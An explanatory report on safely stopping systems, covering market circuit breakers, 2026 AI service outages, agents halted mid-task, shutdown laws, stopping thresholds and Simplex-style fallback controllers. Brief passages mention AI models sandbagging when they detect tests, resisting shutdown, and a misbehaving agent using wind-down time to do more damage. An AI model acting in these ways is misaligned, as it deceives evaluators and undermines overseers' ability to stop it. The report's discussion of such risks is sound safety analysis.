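The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (MWCB) Working Group concluded that the halts appeared to have calmed the market "without causing harm". The exchanges promptly stopped trading in more than 9,000 securities each time, and every stock in the S&P 500 reopened within 15 minutes of the end of the halt. Prices also fluctuated less from second to second after trading resumed. The group consisted of the exchanges, the brokers' self-regulatory body and advisers from large trading and investment firms, so it was partly judging its own members' rules.

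The drop in volatility is weaker evidence than it looks. Three of the halts came within six minutes of the opening, and the first 15 minutes are usually the most volatile part of the day, according to the SEC staff's study of August 2015. Volatility would therefore probably have fallen somewhat without the halts. The halt on 18 March is a better test because it came in the middle of the day. The index fell further after that halt before recovering, which is consistent with either view.

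The group found no sign of a magnet effect. On 11 March the index fell by 6.07% but never reached the 7% threshold, and on 16 March it came within a percentage point of the 13% threshold before turning back. These near misses rule out only a magnet effect strong enough to make a halt certain, not a weaker one that makes a halt more likely. The 13% threshold would also have brought only another 15-minute pause, so traders had less to fear from it than from a closure. The group drew no conclusion about the 20% threshold, which no fall has yet tested.

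Independent tests give mixed results. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* compares changes in trading around the March halts with those in a comparison group. Immediately after reopening, prices were more volatile and the gap between buying and selling prices was wider. But the halts also increased trading and especially attracted buyers for the stocks that had fallen hardest, which is one purpose of a halt. WFE, the exchanges' international trade body, found that selling pressure eased after the halts and that traders tended to hold back just before them rather than rush to sell.

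Chen and colleagues found the opposite pattern before a halt when they studied trades between 2013 and 2020 in S&P 500 futures, contracts that closely follow the index. Vereckey, in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, reports that volatility and trading volume rose as the market approached a threshold, and that volatility rose faster near the threshold itself. The model predicts this, but a market one percentage point from the first threshold has already fallen 6%, and large falls tend to make markets volatile and busy even without a circuit breaker.

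Both findings may be right. WFE looked at the moments before four actual halts, three of which came so soon after the opening that traders had little time to rush their trades. Chen and colleagues covered seven years, in which the market approached the threshold many times without reaching it. Together, the studies suggest that a 15-minute pause has at most a modest magnet effect and helps modestly to bring buyers back. Chen and colleagues saw no obvious signs that the market had stopped working before the March halts, and thought it would probably have been fine without them.

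### Distance, length and reopening

The Chinese and American schemes differ most clearly in the gap between the first and second thresholds, which was two percentage points in China and is six in the United States. Suppose the first pause ends halfway through the day and prices move randomly with a volatility of 3% a day. The chance that prices fall another two points before the close is about 35%, compared with about 0.5% for another six. China's second threshold therefore had a substantial chance of being reached even if nobody rushed to sell.

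The distance to the first threshold should depend on how much prices normally move. Chen told Vereckey that China needed a wider band than the United States because its market is more volatile. Regulators can also set a threshold too tight if they base it on how often prices fell that far in the past, when nobody was selling to avoid a halt. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* proposes triggering the halt at a given level of volatility instead of a given price, which weakens the magnet effect in its model. Chen similarly suggests looking for direct signs that trading has become disorderly.

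The S&P 500 lost about 6% on 4 April 2025, after the United States announced new tariffs. The fall did not reach the American threshold for a halt, so the market stayed open. On 7 April, Japan briefly halted trading in stock index futures, and South Korea suspended computer-driven "program" trading for five minutes. Partial halts like these slow some of the selling while most investors can still buy and sell shares.

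The right length for a pause depends on the problem it is meant to solve. During the Flash Crash of 2010, the Chicago exchange CME paused trading in its S&P 500 futures for five seconds, and the wider market began to recover at about the same time. Five seconds may be enough for trading programs to stop reacting to one another, but an investor who has to send a broker $900 needs longer. *Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges* (2023) simulates a burst of mistaken orders, and the halt helps because part of the burst passes while nobody can trade. If a faulty program would send bad orders for ten minutes, a five-minute pause keeps out about half of them. A longer pause keeps out more, but it also leaves investors exposed for longer to news they cannot act on. By the reasoning in Chen's model, that gives them more reason to sell beforehand.

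Reopening a market carries its own risks, and exchanges have improved their reopening rules more than any others. In March 2020, some exchanges could extend a reopening auction when the price was too far off, but Nasdaq could not yet do so after a market-wide halt. The MWCB Working Group found that exchange-traded products were less likely to pause again within half an hour if their exchange could extend the auction. Products on different exchanges may differ in other ways, but fewer repeat pauses are what the 2017 reforms were meant to achieve. Nasdaq has since adopted the same method.

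CME now also reopens its S&P 500 futures five minutes before the stock market reopens, so that investors can see how others value the market before placing orders. CME made this change in October 2020, so it was not tested in the four halts in March of that year.

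## Stopping AI models and agents that other services rely on

A company may not know that its software depends on a particular AI model until the model stops, whereas stock traders know in advance what conditions will cause a circuit breaker to stop the market.

Most businesses that use a large AI model don't have their own copy. The model runs in data centres that its developer owns or rents, and other companies' software sends it requests through an API (application programming interface). A clinic might buy note-writing software from a small firm, and that software might send each recording to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. OpenAI's servers depend on another company's network. If the model or the network stops, so does the clinic's software, even though nothing in the clinic has failed. A bank's help desk and a programmer's coding tool may use the same model and stop at the same time. On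 20 April 2026, an outage hit OpenAI's API, which many businesses use to power their own applications (Abdullahi, 2026, *ChatGPT Outage Hits Thousands of Users Worldwide, OpenAI Investigates*).

### Outages in 2026

On 23 July 2026, some users of ChatGPT, OpenAI's API and its coding agent Codex began getting errors or slow answers at 7:44 a.m. Pacific time. OpenAI (2026) blamed failed network maintenance at an infrastructure provider, which disrupted traffic into and out of one region. Service first recovered at 11:16 a.m., but the provider's automatic protection against denial-of-service attacks then disrupted the network again, and the problems lasted until about 2:26 p.m.

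This kind of protection blocks the floods of traffic that attackers use to overwhelm a network. Many programs automatically repeat failed requests, so a service that comes back online may receive a surge that looks like an attack. If the protection misclassified returning customers as attackers, it caused the second disruption by wrongly blocking them during the restart.

BTW Media reported that OpenAI opened its public incident record at 8:36 a.m., 52 minutes after the errors began. Until then, a customer could have wasted time looking for a fault in its own software. Almost two hours later, OpenAI had still not disclosed what share of requests were failing or how many customers were affected, so outsiders could not tell how many other services had stopped.

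Two days later, a faulty configuration update disrupted an internal service that handles logins and other critical functions. OpenAI (2026) reports two periods of errors, lasting 51 and 34 minutes. It was the company's fourth disruption in four days, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI hit by another outage as ChatGPT, Codex, and APIs stumble together* (2026). ChatGPT and the API both had errors, so a business might have lost both its API-based software and its backup plan of having staff use ChatGPT by hand.

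Customers of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had a similar problem on 23 November. IsAIDownNow's *Claude problems on 23 November 2026* (2026) records 78 minutes of trouble. It quotes a company notice that listed five models and "other Claude models", so switching to another Claude model was not a reliable workaround. Anthropic announced a fix after 18 minutes, but IsAIDownNow did not record normal service until an hour later.

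Switching to a different company's model offers better protection, but customers have to prepare for it. They need an account with the second company, permission to send it their data, and prompts they have tested on its model, since a prompt that works well with one model may work badly with another. The second company may also be having trouble at the same time. *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok down for several users globally* (Kapoor, 2026) reported that people had problems with all three services on 3 September, and some also had problems with Google's Gemini. The report relied on Downdetector, which collects complaints from users, so it does not show whether the problems had a common cause.

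One outage could also cause another. Suppose a large provider handles 100,000 requests a second, and a smaller one handles 40,000 and has room for 10,000 more. If a fifth of the large provider's traffic switches over automatically, the smaller one receives an extra 20,000 requests a second and may start failing. It could reject the extra requests to protect its existing customers, but then the customers who sent them would have no backup.

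### An agent halted halfway

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, using tools to run commands, edit files or send messages. Stopping one partway may leave changes half-made, rather than just an unfinished answer as with a chatbot. Two of Anthropic's agent products, Claude Code and Claude Cowork, were among the services that had errors on 23 November, so some agents probably stopped mid-task.

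Suppose a clinic asks an agent to move 40,000 patient records from an old database to a new one, 1,000 at a time. The agent reads each batch into temporary memory, deletes it from the old database and writes it to the new one. Somebody stops the agent after it has deleted the 13th batch but before it has written any of that batch to the new database. The new database now holds 12,000 records and the old one 27,000. The other 1,000 were only in temporary memory, so they were lost when the agent shut down. Both databases still work, so the clinic may not notice the loss until one of those patients arrives.

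Changing the order of the steps would prevent this. If the agent copies a batch, checks the copy and only then deletes the original, every record is always in at least one database. A halt may leave some records in both, but the clinic can find the duplicates if each record has a unique number. If staff edit the old copies during the move, the two versions will differ.

Databases also offer transactions, which are groups of changes that take effect completely or not at all. If a program disconnects before confirming a transaction, the database discards the changes. If a transaction spans two databases, a coordinating program has to check that both are ready and then send both the command to confirm the changes. If the coordinator stops between the check and the command, the databases may keep the records locked until it is running again. The clinic loses no data, but a receptionist may be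 unable to update a patient's file.

### Checkpoints and rollback

A checkpoint is a saved state from which an agent can resume. An agent that saves one every ten minutes loses about five minutes of work on average if it stops without warning.

The contents of the checkpoint also matter. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) classifies 12 checkpoint systems for agents by what they restore. Some save the agent's conversation, memory and pending steps, but not the files and running programs it was using. With LangGraph, a framework for building agents, a resumed agent repeats every step after the checkpoint, including its tool calls.

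In the clinic, if the last checkpoint came just before the 13th batch, the resumed agent would look for that batch's 1,000 records in the old database and find nothing. It might treat the batch as empty and go on to the 14th. The agent can resume safely only if its notes and the databases are restored to the same moment. *AgentRewind* (2026) presents a system that restores an agent's context and environment together, while keeping information from earlier attempts.

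An agent that forgets a failed attempt may repeat it. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) describes a method that gives the model choosing a checkpoint the number of times the agent has already returned to each one without solving the task. The method also reserves rollback for cases where an earlier action or saved state caused the problem, because going back would not help if, for example, the new database were offline.

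Rollback can also erase other people's work. If receptionists have added 60 appointments since the checkpoint, restoring the whole database deletes those too. The agent's software needs to undo only the agent's own changes, or lock everyone else out of the database until the task is finished.

### Payments and emails

An agent cannot roll back a payment or an email. *Repeating Work Can Lower Energy per Successful Goal in LLM Agents* (2026) tests ways of recovering from brief failures. It notes that rollback works only with tools whose state the software can restore, and that outside effects that can't be reversed need separate safeguards.

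An agent that halts after paying an invoice but before recording the payment may pay again if it resumes from an earlier checkpoint. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a security analysis of five agent frameworks that demonstrated a similar double payment. The paper also describes a system called ACRFence, which logs irreversible effects so that a restored agent either reuses the logged result or continues as a separate branch. This works only if somebody has identified which effects are irreversible. Another remedy in the paper sends outgoing actions through a queue designed so that submitting the same action twice has no further effect.

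A third system, Planarian, records a compensating action for each change the agent makes on a remote system, and carries out these actions during a rollback. The compensating action for a hotel booking is a cancellation, which the hotel may charge for, and for a payment it is a refund, which the recipient may refuse. An agent usually can't recall a mistaken email, so it can only send a correction.

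Leaving irreversible steps until the end therefore limits the harm from a halt. If the clinic's agent emailed patients their new login details after each batch, a halt after the 12th batch would leave 12,000 people with logins to an unfinished system. Sending the emails only after the agent had moved and checked every record would avoid this.

### Time to wind down

An agent can avoid many half-finished changes if it has a short time to wind down. After the stop command, it starts no new work and has perhaps 30 seconds to finish or undo the current batch before the software cuts it off. That is enough time if a batch takes 20 seconds.

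An agent that is being stopped for misbehaving could use those 30 seconds to do more damage. It is safer to cut off the model immediately and leave the last step to a simple program that can only complete the copy or restore the deleted records. This program would also help in an outage, when the model stops responding without warning.

### What laws and codes require

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to be able to shut them down completely. The requirement covered training and all copies under the developer's control, but not copies that other people ran after the developer released the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. When carrying out a full shutdown, the developer would have had to consider, "as appropriate", the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure.

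According to an analysis by the California Assembly, the bill would also have required owners of large computing clusters to be able to shut down any resources that customers were using to train an advanced model. Stopping training does not take a service away from anyone, but suddenly disconnecting such a large load can disturb the power grid.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure, so that it halts "in a safe state". The Act does not define a safe state. Kopetz considers it a condition of the thing being controlled. On that view, the clinic's agent would reach a safe state only if every patient record still existed somewhere.

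Article 14 does not apply yet, because an amending law postponed the duties for high-risk systems. Cooley says that law entered into force on 27 July 2026. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI embedded in products, according to Data Protection Report (2026). Stand-alone systems include certain safety components in water and electricity supply. Article 14 covers the high-risk system, such as a water company's control software, not the general-purpose model it may call on. If the developer halts that model, the water company's software still has to reach a safe state by itself.

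Montana's legislature considered stricter rules for infrastructure. As introduced, *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025) would have required anyone using AI to control critical infrastructure to be able to disable the AI's control and return to human control within a reasonable time. Like SB 1047, it would have required them to consider what a full shutdown might disrupt. They would also have had to test a policy for continuing operations without the AI, including a fallback, and review it every year.

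Legislators removed all these duties before the governor signed the bill on 16 April 2025. The enacted section, Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025), requires only that the operator develop a reasonable risk management policy after deploying the AI. The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) also limits this duty to AI that makes, or is a substantial factor in, a "consequential decision". It does not define the term, so it is unclear whether the law covers software that adjusts a water plant's valves every few seconds. MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* notes that the shutdown requirement is gone, but Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025) still lists the law under a title that mentions "requiring shutdowns".

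On 14 September 2026, Microsoft published a 37-page draft code of conduct for its own MAI models, to guide development from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* (Hennis, 2026) explains that the models must never resist interruption or shutdown. They must not work past an agreed stopping condition without new authorisation, and they must fail at a task if completing it would meaningfully violate the code. The draft does not cover other models that Microsoft hosts, and the company is not yet using it in training.

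A model can obey all these rules and still leave work half done. If the agreed stopping condition is 6 p.m., the clinic's agent might stop just after deleting a batch of records it hasn't yet copied. It would be safer to let it finish that batch. A model that abandons a task because finishing would violate the code may also have made half the changes already. The draft also requires the model to show people any lasting operation before carrying it out, so a reviewer who saw that the agent planned to delete records before copying them could correct the order.

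### Should developers weigh the harm of a shutdown?

A clause like the one in SB 1047 could make it easier for developers to avoid shutting down a model. A developer that earns money from a model has a reason to exaggerate the disruption a shutdown would cause, and the words "as appropriate" leave it a lot of discretion. The excuse for not shutting down a model also gets stronger as more hospitals and utilities rely on it, so the most widely used models might be the hardest to stop.

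On the other hand, a shutdown mechanism does not protect anyone if people are too afraid to use it. At Torrance, ExxonMobil's managers put off a full shutdown partly because they feared it. An executive who thinks a shutdown will cut off hospitals will probably hesitate too, even if the clause on disruption is deleted from the law, because the hospitals will still depend on the model.

SB 1047's disruption clause was also weaker than an exception, because developers would still have needed the ability to shut down their models. The clause would have required them to consider disruption, which might have meant warning hospitals before a shutdown.

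Both sides have reason to want shutdowns to do less harm. Suppose shutting down a model would cause $50 million of disruption, and leaving it running would cause $1 billion of damage if it is dangerous. A shutdown is then worthwhile if the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 5%. If customers have tested backups and the disruption falls to $5 million, the threshold drops to 0.5%. The developer can then act on much weaker evidence, and a mistaken shutdown does a tenth of the harm.

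Montana's abandoned testing requirement would have helped to reduce that harm by making infrastructure operators find out whether they could manage without the AI. Regular tests might also show whether staff had lost the skills needed to take over, as the Polish doctors may have.

Some services will still be unprepared when a developer needs to stop a model. A law could let the developer delay the shutdown to warn them, but for no more than, say, one hour. Hospitals would have some time to switch to their backups, and the developer could not cite disruption to keep the model running indefinitely. An hour would be too long if the model were already helping someone break into power stations, so the law would need to require an immediate stop when serious harm was under way.

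## How fallback states limit the harm of false and malicious stops

A developer deciding whether to shut down an AI model has to weigh the disruption against the chance that the model is dangerous. The same calculation applies to stopping a car, a refinery or an insulin pump, and in each case the disruption depends heavily on the fallback state.

### When to stop

Suppose stopping a system causes harm S whether or not it is unsafe, continuing causes harm C if it is unsafe, and the chance that it is unsafe is p. Continuing then causes an average harm of pC, so stopping is better when pC exceeds S, that is, when p exceeds S/C. Only this ratio matters, so S and C can be in any shared unit.

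| Situation | S | C | Stop if the chance of danger exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 1 | 100 | 1% |
| Blackout, when stopped cars block fire engines | 20 | 100 | 20% |
| Ordinary day with a better fallback | 0.2 | 100 | 0.2% |

*The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) applies this rule to Aesop's fable. Answering the boy's cry costs six villagers an hour's work each at $10 an hour, or $60 in total, and a wolf would kill three sheep worth $600 in total. The boy should therefore cry wolf whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is more than 10%, even if 90% of his alarms turn out to be false. In the same way, a machine with a threshold of 1% may be working as it should even if it stops needlessly 99 times for each accident it prevents.

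The threshold for stopping has to change when the harm from stopping or carrying on changes. A car that estimates a 5% chance of danger ahead should stop on an ordinary day but carry on in the blackout. It may still stop more often that night, because dark junctions are more dangerous. *Removable Defects* (2026) applies the rule to systems that either act alone or pass a decision to someone else, and treats it as a design mistake if nobody can adjust the threshold as the stakes change. Tan (2026) shows in *Wait and See* that when the choice comes up repeatedly while the risk grows, the best policy is still to act once the chance of failure passes a threshold.

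When a stop does less harm, it can be used sooner and more people can be trusted with it. Suppose a factory lets 1,000 workers stop its production line instead of ten, and each worker stops it by mistake once in 20 years. Mistaken stops rise from one every two years to 50 a year. If each does one unit of harm, letting the extra workers stop the line is worthwhile only if it prevents a 100-unit accident about every two years. If a fallback state cuts the harm of each mistaken stop to 0.2 units, preventing one such accident about every ten years is enough.

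The rule assumes that stopping prevents all the harm. If it prevents only half, the threshold for stopping doubles. If stopping adds to the danger, as inserting the control rods at Chernobyl did at first, a high chance of danger is no longer a reason to stop.

### Unknown chances and other people's costs

Engineers rarely have a good estimate of p, the probability of danger. Suppose a warning light comes on during 99% of trips with a real fault and 1% of trips without one. If one trip in 10,000 has a fault, the chance of danger when the light comes on is about 1%. If one trip in 1,000 has a fault, it is about 9%. If stopping does 5 units of harm and an accident does 100, the car should stop only when the chance of danger is above 5%, so an engineer who is unsure how common faults are cannot tell whether it should stop. If a fallback state reduces the harm of stopping to 0.2 units, the threshold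 falls to 0.2%, and the car should stop under either estimate.

Testing can narrow the uncertainty, but only for fairly common dangers. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) considers tests in which people try to provoke harmful output from an AI model. Ruling out a harm rate of 1%, with a 5% risk of error, takes 299 tests with no harmful result. By the same calculation, ruling out one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 tests. The tests also have to resemble real use, and Kaur notes that some models can deliberately underperform when they detect a test.

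The costs also fall on different people. If a stop in a blackout costs a taxi company 1 and everyone else 19, a company that counts only its own share will set its threshold for stopping at 1% instead of 20%, so its cars will stop too readily. A company that bears the whole cost of stopping but only a tenth of the cost of accidents will set its threshold too high. Making the company pay for blocked fire engines, as California's new penalties partly do, brings its threshold closer to the right level.

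People may also stop cooperating if false alarms are frequent. In the simplest model that Roulston and Smith examine, users ignore more warnings as the probability threshold for issuing them falls. Even if responding costs almost nothing, the best threshold is about 58%, close to the 60% that Britain's weather service used for early warnings of severe weather. Plant operators who bypass a shutdown system behave much like these users. Voting among sensors reduces the number of false stops, and a good fallback makes each one less annoying, so either may make operators more willing to leave the protection on.

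### Stopping a fleet in batches

When many machines stop together, the harm often grows faster than their number. Suppose one crew frees stalled cars one at a time, taking two minutes for each. The tenth car waits 20 minutes and the hundredth waits 200. The combined time that cars block the road is 110 minutes for ten cars and 10,100 minutes for 100, so it grows roughly with the square of the number of cars.

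If N cars stopping together do harm aN², where a is a constant, then k equal batches do a(N/k)² each, or aN²/k in total. Stopping the cars in k batches therefore cuts the harm by a factor of k. In the example, ten batches of ten cars block the road for a total of 1,100 minutes, about a tenth as long as when all the cars stop together. For this to work, the crew must clear each batch before the next one stops, so the batches have to be 20 minutes apart. If they are ten minutes apart, the crew falls behind and the total rises to 5,600 minutes.

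If the danger is real, stopping the cars in batches prolongs it. With batches 20 minutes apart, the last cars stop three hours after the first, and the fleet spends a combined 9,000 minutes driving with a possible fault. The batches also avoid 9,000 minutes of blocking the road, so they are worthwhile if an hour of driving with the suspected fault does less harm, on average, than an hour of blocking. A company might reasonably use them when its cars lose access to a booking server, but it should stop all the cars at once if they may be failing to detect pedestrians.

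### Slowing down before stopping

Some machines do not need to stop. Ride-through keeps a power plant connected during a brief fault, and a car or chemical plant may be able to run at reduced speed or output while someone investigates.

Doctors face a similar choice when they can withhold treatment, treat immediately or order a test first. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two thresholds for the chance of disease. The doctor should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, test between the two, and treat above the higher one.

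Suppose an accident with a machine would cause 100 units of harm. A full stop prevents all of that harm but causes 1 unit itself, while slowing down prevents 80% of it and causes 0.2 units. If p is the chance of an accident during normal running, the expected harm is 100p from running normally, 0.2 + 20p from slowing down, and 1 from stopping. To minimize expected harm, the machine should slow down when p passes 0.25% and stop when p passes 4%. Without the slower mode, it should run normally until p passes 1% and then stop completely. The slower mode therefore lets it react sooner and stop less often.

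Slowing down fails if it does little to reduce the danger. A car that cannot detect whether someone is underneath it should not move, even at walking pace. Slowing down also fails if nobody resolves the doubt that prompted it, because the machine may then stay for days in a state that its designers meant to last an hour. ExxonMobil's refinery at Torrance, for example, exploded after almost two days in standby.

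### A simple controller behind a complex one

A reduced mode requires a controller that still works when the main one may be faulty. The Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered, pairs a complex controller that engineers cannot fully verify with a simple one that they have verified. A decision module switches to the simple controller when necessary.

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates the idea with two programs that sort a list. One is fast but unverified, and the other is slow but proven correct. The fast program is allowed to rearrange the items but not change them, and a checker then tests whether they are in order, which takes much less work than sorting them. If the list is late or out of order, the slow program sorts it instead, so the result is always correct, however bad the fast program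 is.

The decision module in a moving machine can check whether the backup could still recover after the machine carries out a command, even though it often cannot determine whether the command is correct. A car heading for a wall at speed v and braking with deceleration a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. At 72 km/h, braking at 8 metres per second squared, that is 25 metres, so no controller can stop a car 24 metres from the wall in time. If switching to the backup takes half a second, the car travels another 10 metres before it starts to brake, so the switch has to begin at least 35 metres from the wall.

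A gentler backup has to intervene sooner. If it brakes at only 4 metres per second squared, the car needs 50 metres to stop, and the main controller has less freedom. According to *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), some designs reduce this restriction by using several backups instead of one.

Sha cites the Boeing 777 as a working example. Its normal flight-control software is complex, but its secondary controller uses methods from the Boeing 747 that had been in service for more than 25 years. When the normal software is in control, the aircraft should stay within conditions where the secondary controller can keep it stable.

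Engineers call this general approach runtime assurance, because the protection works while the system is running. The backup can keep the machine moving instead of bringing it to rest. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the examples of an aeroplane that flies in a safe circle and a spacecraft that moves to a safe orbit.

Researchers now apply Simplex to AI. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends it for machines with learned components because realistic ones cannot yet be fully verified. *GURU* (2026) extends it to a hierarchy of AI agents, with a rules engine that chooses between the agents and verified programs. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) adapts it for agents that change cloud computing systems. This version's protection is only probabilistic, because judging whether a proposed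 change is a mistake is harder than calculating a braking distance.

A Simplex backup can fail in several ways. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), a safety filter has to meet its deadlines, use fresh information about the machine's state, and have a feasible alternative. A power fault can also affect components that are otherwise isolated from each other. The backup also needs a different design from the main controller, so that one bug cannot disable both.

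Even a backup that works can be too cautious. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) made a simulated car's main software miss an obstacle. When the obstacle was in the car's lane, the car crashed in all ten runs without a safety layer and never crashed with one. When the obstacle was harmlessly beside the lane, a car whose safety layer could only order a full stop finished its route in one run out of ten. A car whose safety layer could ease off the accelerator when the obstacle was in the next lane finished seven runs out of ten, and neither car hit anything.

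The simulated roads had no other traffic, and the researchers assumed that the sensors worked and the car detected its lane correctly. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a stop-only fallback causes needless stops than that the graded fallback would be safe in a city.

### Local fallbacks, people and recovery

A machine that has lost its connection cannot use a backup that runs on a distant server. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), Nesti, Salamini and colleagues put a neural network and a simple controller in isolated compartments on the same on-board chip. If the network misbehaves or answers too late, the simple controller takes over without outside communication. In tests on a pendulum and a small rover, this arrangement prevented faults caused by the neural network.

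A local fallback can still fail if the chip loses power, since both controllers run on that chip. It may also lack recent information, such as a road closure announced after the connection failed. Nesti and colleagues warn that switching back and forth between two controllers can make a machine unstable. One remedy is for the backup to keep control until the machine meets a separate condition, such as passing a check by a human operator.

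Handing control to people works only if somebody can respond in time. In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness in a tight turn over Arizona, and the student's F-16 fighter went into a dive. A cockpit warning to pull up went off, and an instructor in another aircraft ordered the student three times by radio to recover. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the automatic system Auto GCAS then levelled the wings and pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground. A handover can also fail if too many machines require the same people at once.

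Finally, a fallback needs a plan for returning to normal, because removing the original cause may not be enough. In a blog post, Brooker (2021) describes computer services that stay stuck after a brief failure. Suppose a service can answer 100 requests a second and normally receives 90, and its customers give up and try again after ten seconds. A 20-second failure leaves 1,800 requests waiting, which take 18 seconds to clear. The service then works at full capacity answering requests that customers have already abandoned and sent again, and the repeated requests keep the queue from shrinking.

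The operator can break this cycle by discarding the expired requests and readmitting customers gradually. But staff need to have practised the plan, and the plan must not rely on anything that failed in the same event. In Spain's blackout, telephone failures slowed power restoration.

### Malicious stops

If an attacker can only trigger a stop, each attack can do no more harm than the stop itself. A fallback that reduces this harm by four-fifths therefore reduces the attacker's gain by the same fraction. But the attacker can choose when to trigger the stop, so designers should consider how much harm it would do at the worst time, such as during a blackout. If one trigger stops a whole fleet, the harm may also grow with the square of the fleet's size.

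Triggering a stop may take no skill. Protesters stopped Cruise's driverless cars by putting traffic cones on their hoods. A company can make the trigger harder to reach, but this also delays people who have a good reason to use it. With a better fallback state, the company can keep the trigger easy to reach, and attackers gain less from using it.

In August 2023, unauthorised people repeatedly stopped trains in Poland. On the night of 25 August, the stops delayed more than 20 services in one province (Notes from Poland, *Policeman among those arrested over disruption of Poland's train system*, 2023). By the end of the weekend, the incidents had stopped or delayed nearly 100 trains in at least four regions (Radio Poland, *False emergency signals stop trains across Poland*, 2023). On 29 August, 25 more passenger trains were stopped and delayed by an average of seven minutes (TVN24, *Another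 series of train stoppages due to false alarms*). Nobody was injured in the weekend's incidents (ASIS International, *Polish Pranksters or Russian Saboteurs*), and the railway operator said the stops on 29 August had not endangered passengers.

The harm was small because a train halted behind working signals is close to its safe state, and it can leave as soon as staff confirm the alarm was false. Stopping 25 driverless cars in the middle lanes of a motorway would have been far more dangerous.

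A much worse disruption in March 2022 shows why a quick restart matters. Electronic traffic control systems failed, stopping traffic on about 80% of Poland's railways. Zubrzycka-Wasil, in *Crisis Management System on Rail Networks in Poland*, reports that 457 trains were cancelled and 1,328 delayed, often by more than two hours. The trains could not leave after a few minutes because the equipment that directed them was out of order. Poland's state auditors found that the railway operator had not given the rail regulator advance notice of remedies that could disrupt traffic on nearly the whole network.

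A fallback state limits an attacker's gain only if the victim can leave it without the attacker's help. Zubrzycka-Wasil mentions a suspicion that a manufacturer had programmed trains to stop working after rival companies serviced them. The company maintaining the trains hired hackers to find out why they would not run.

The limit on harm also disappears if false stops lead people to switch off the protection. An attacker who stops a plant every night for a month may do little direct damage, but if the operators then bypass the shutdown system, the next real danger could cause a loss of C instead of S.

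### Can a fallback make things worse?

Complex fallbacks add their own faults. AWS's *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems* warns that fallback strategies can cause more problems than they fix, and that a bad one may take years to cause damage. An error in a rarely used fallback can go unnoticed until an emergency, so staff need to test the fallback regularly.

Whether a fallback is worth the extra complexity depends on how much harm the real danger would do. Suppose a plain stop fails once in every 1,000 times it is needed, while a fallback with five equally reliable steps fails about five times. If one stop in 100 responds to a real danger that would do 100 units of harm, the extra failures add only 0.004 to the average harm per stop, while cutting S from 1 to 0.2 removes 0.8. If the danger would do 100,000 units of harm, the extra failures add 4, and the plain stop is better.

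A faulty fallback can also cause an accident where there was no danger. A navigation fault could make Auto GCAS roll an aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Its designers therefore ranked "do no harm" first, not interfering with the pilot second and preventing collisions third. The system does not activate if it detects a fault in equipment it relies on. The ranking also helped pilots accept the system. One pilot warned that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch it off. This approach suits an aircraft with a pilot, but a driverless car that disabled its only fallback would have no backup.

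A system with several fallbacks might also choose a mild one when it ought to stop. Some AI researchers fear that an advanced system pursuing a goal would resist shutdown because it could not achieve the goal once it was off. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) finds that the leading arguments need substantial further assumptions to show that such systems would be catastrophically hard to shut down. But a system could miss a needed stop without resisting shutdown, either because it underestimates the danger or because a manager who loses money from every stop has set its threshold for stopping too high.

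The component that decides when to stop should be separate from the one doing the work. *Removable Defects* notes that a system's confidence in its own decisions is generally not the best guide to when it should pass them to someone else. Simplex's decision module meets this requirement as long as the main controller cannot alter the module or its threshold.

An authorised person should also be able to override the milder fallbacks and order a full stop. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) caution in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that an off switch relies on the assumption that stopping creates no greater hazard, and they treat the switch as one part of a wider plan for intervention. The person giving the order therefore needs to know what the stop will interrupt.

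A time limit on reduced operation adds further protection. If a car may drive slowly for at most ten minutes before it has to park, slowing down by mistake adds at most ten minutes of exposure to risk. A ventilator cannot have such a limit because stopping it could kill the patient.
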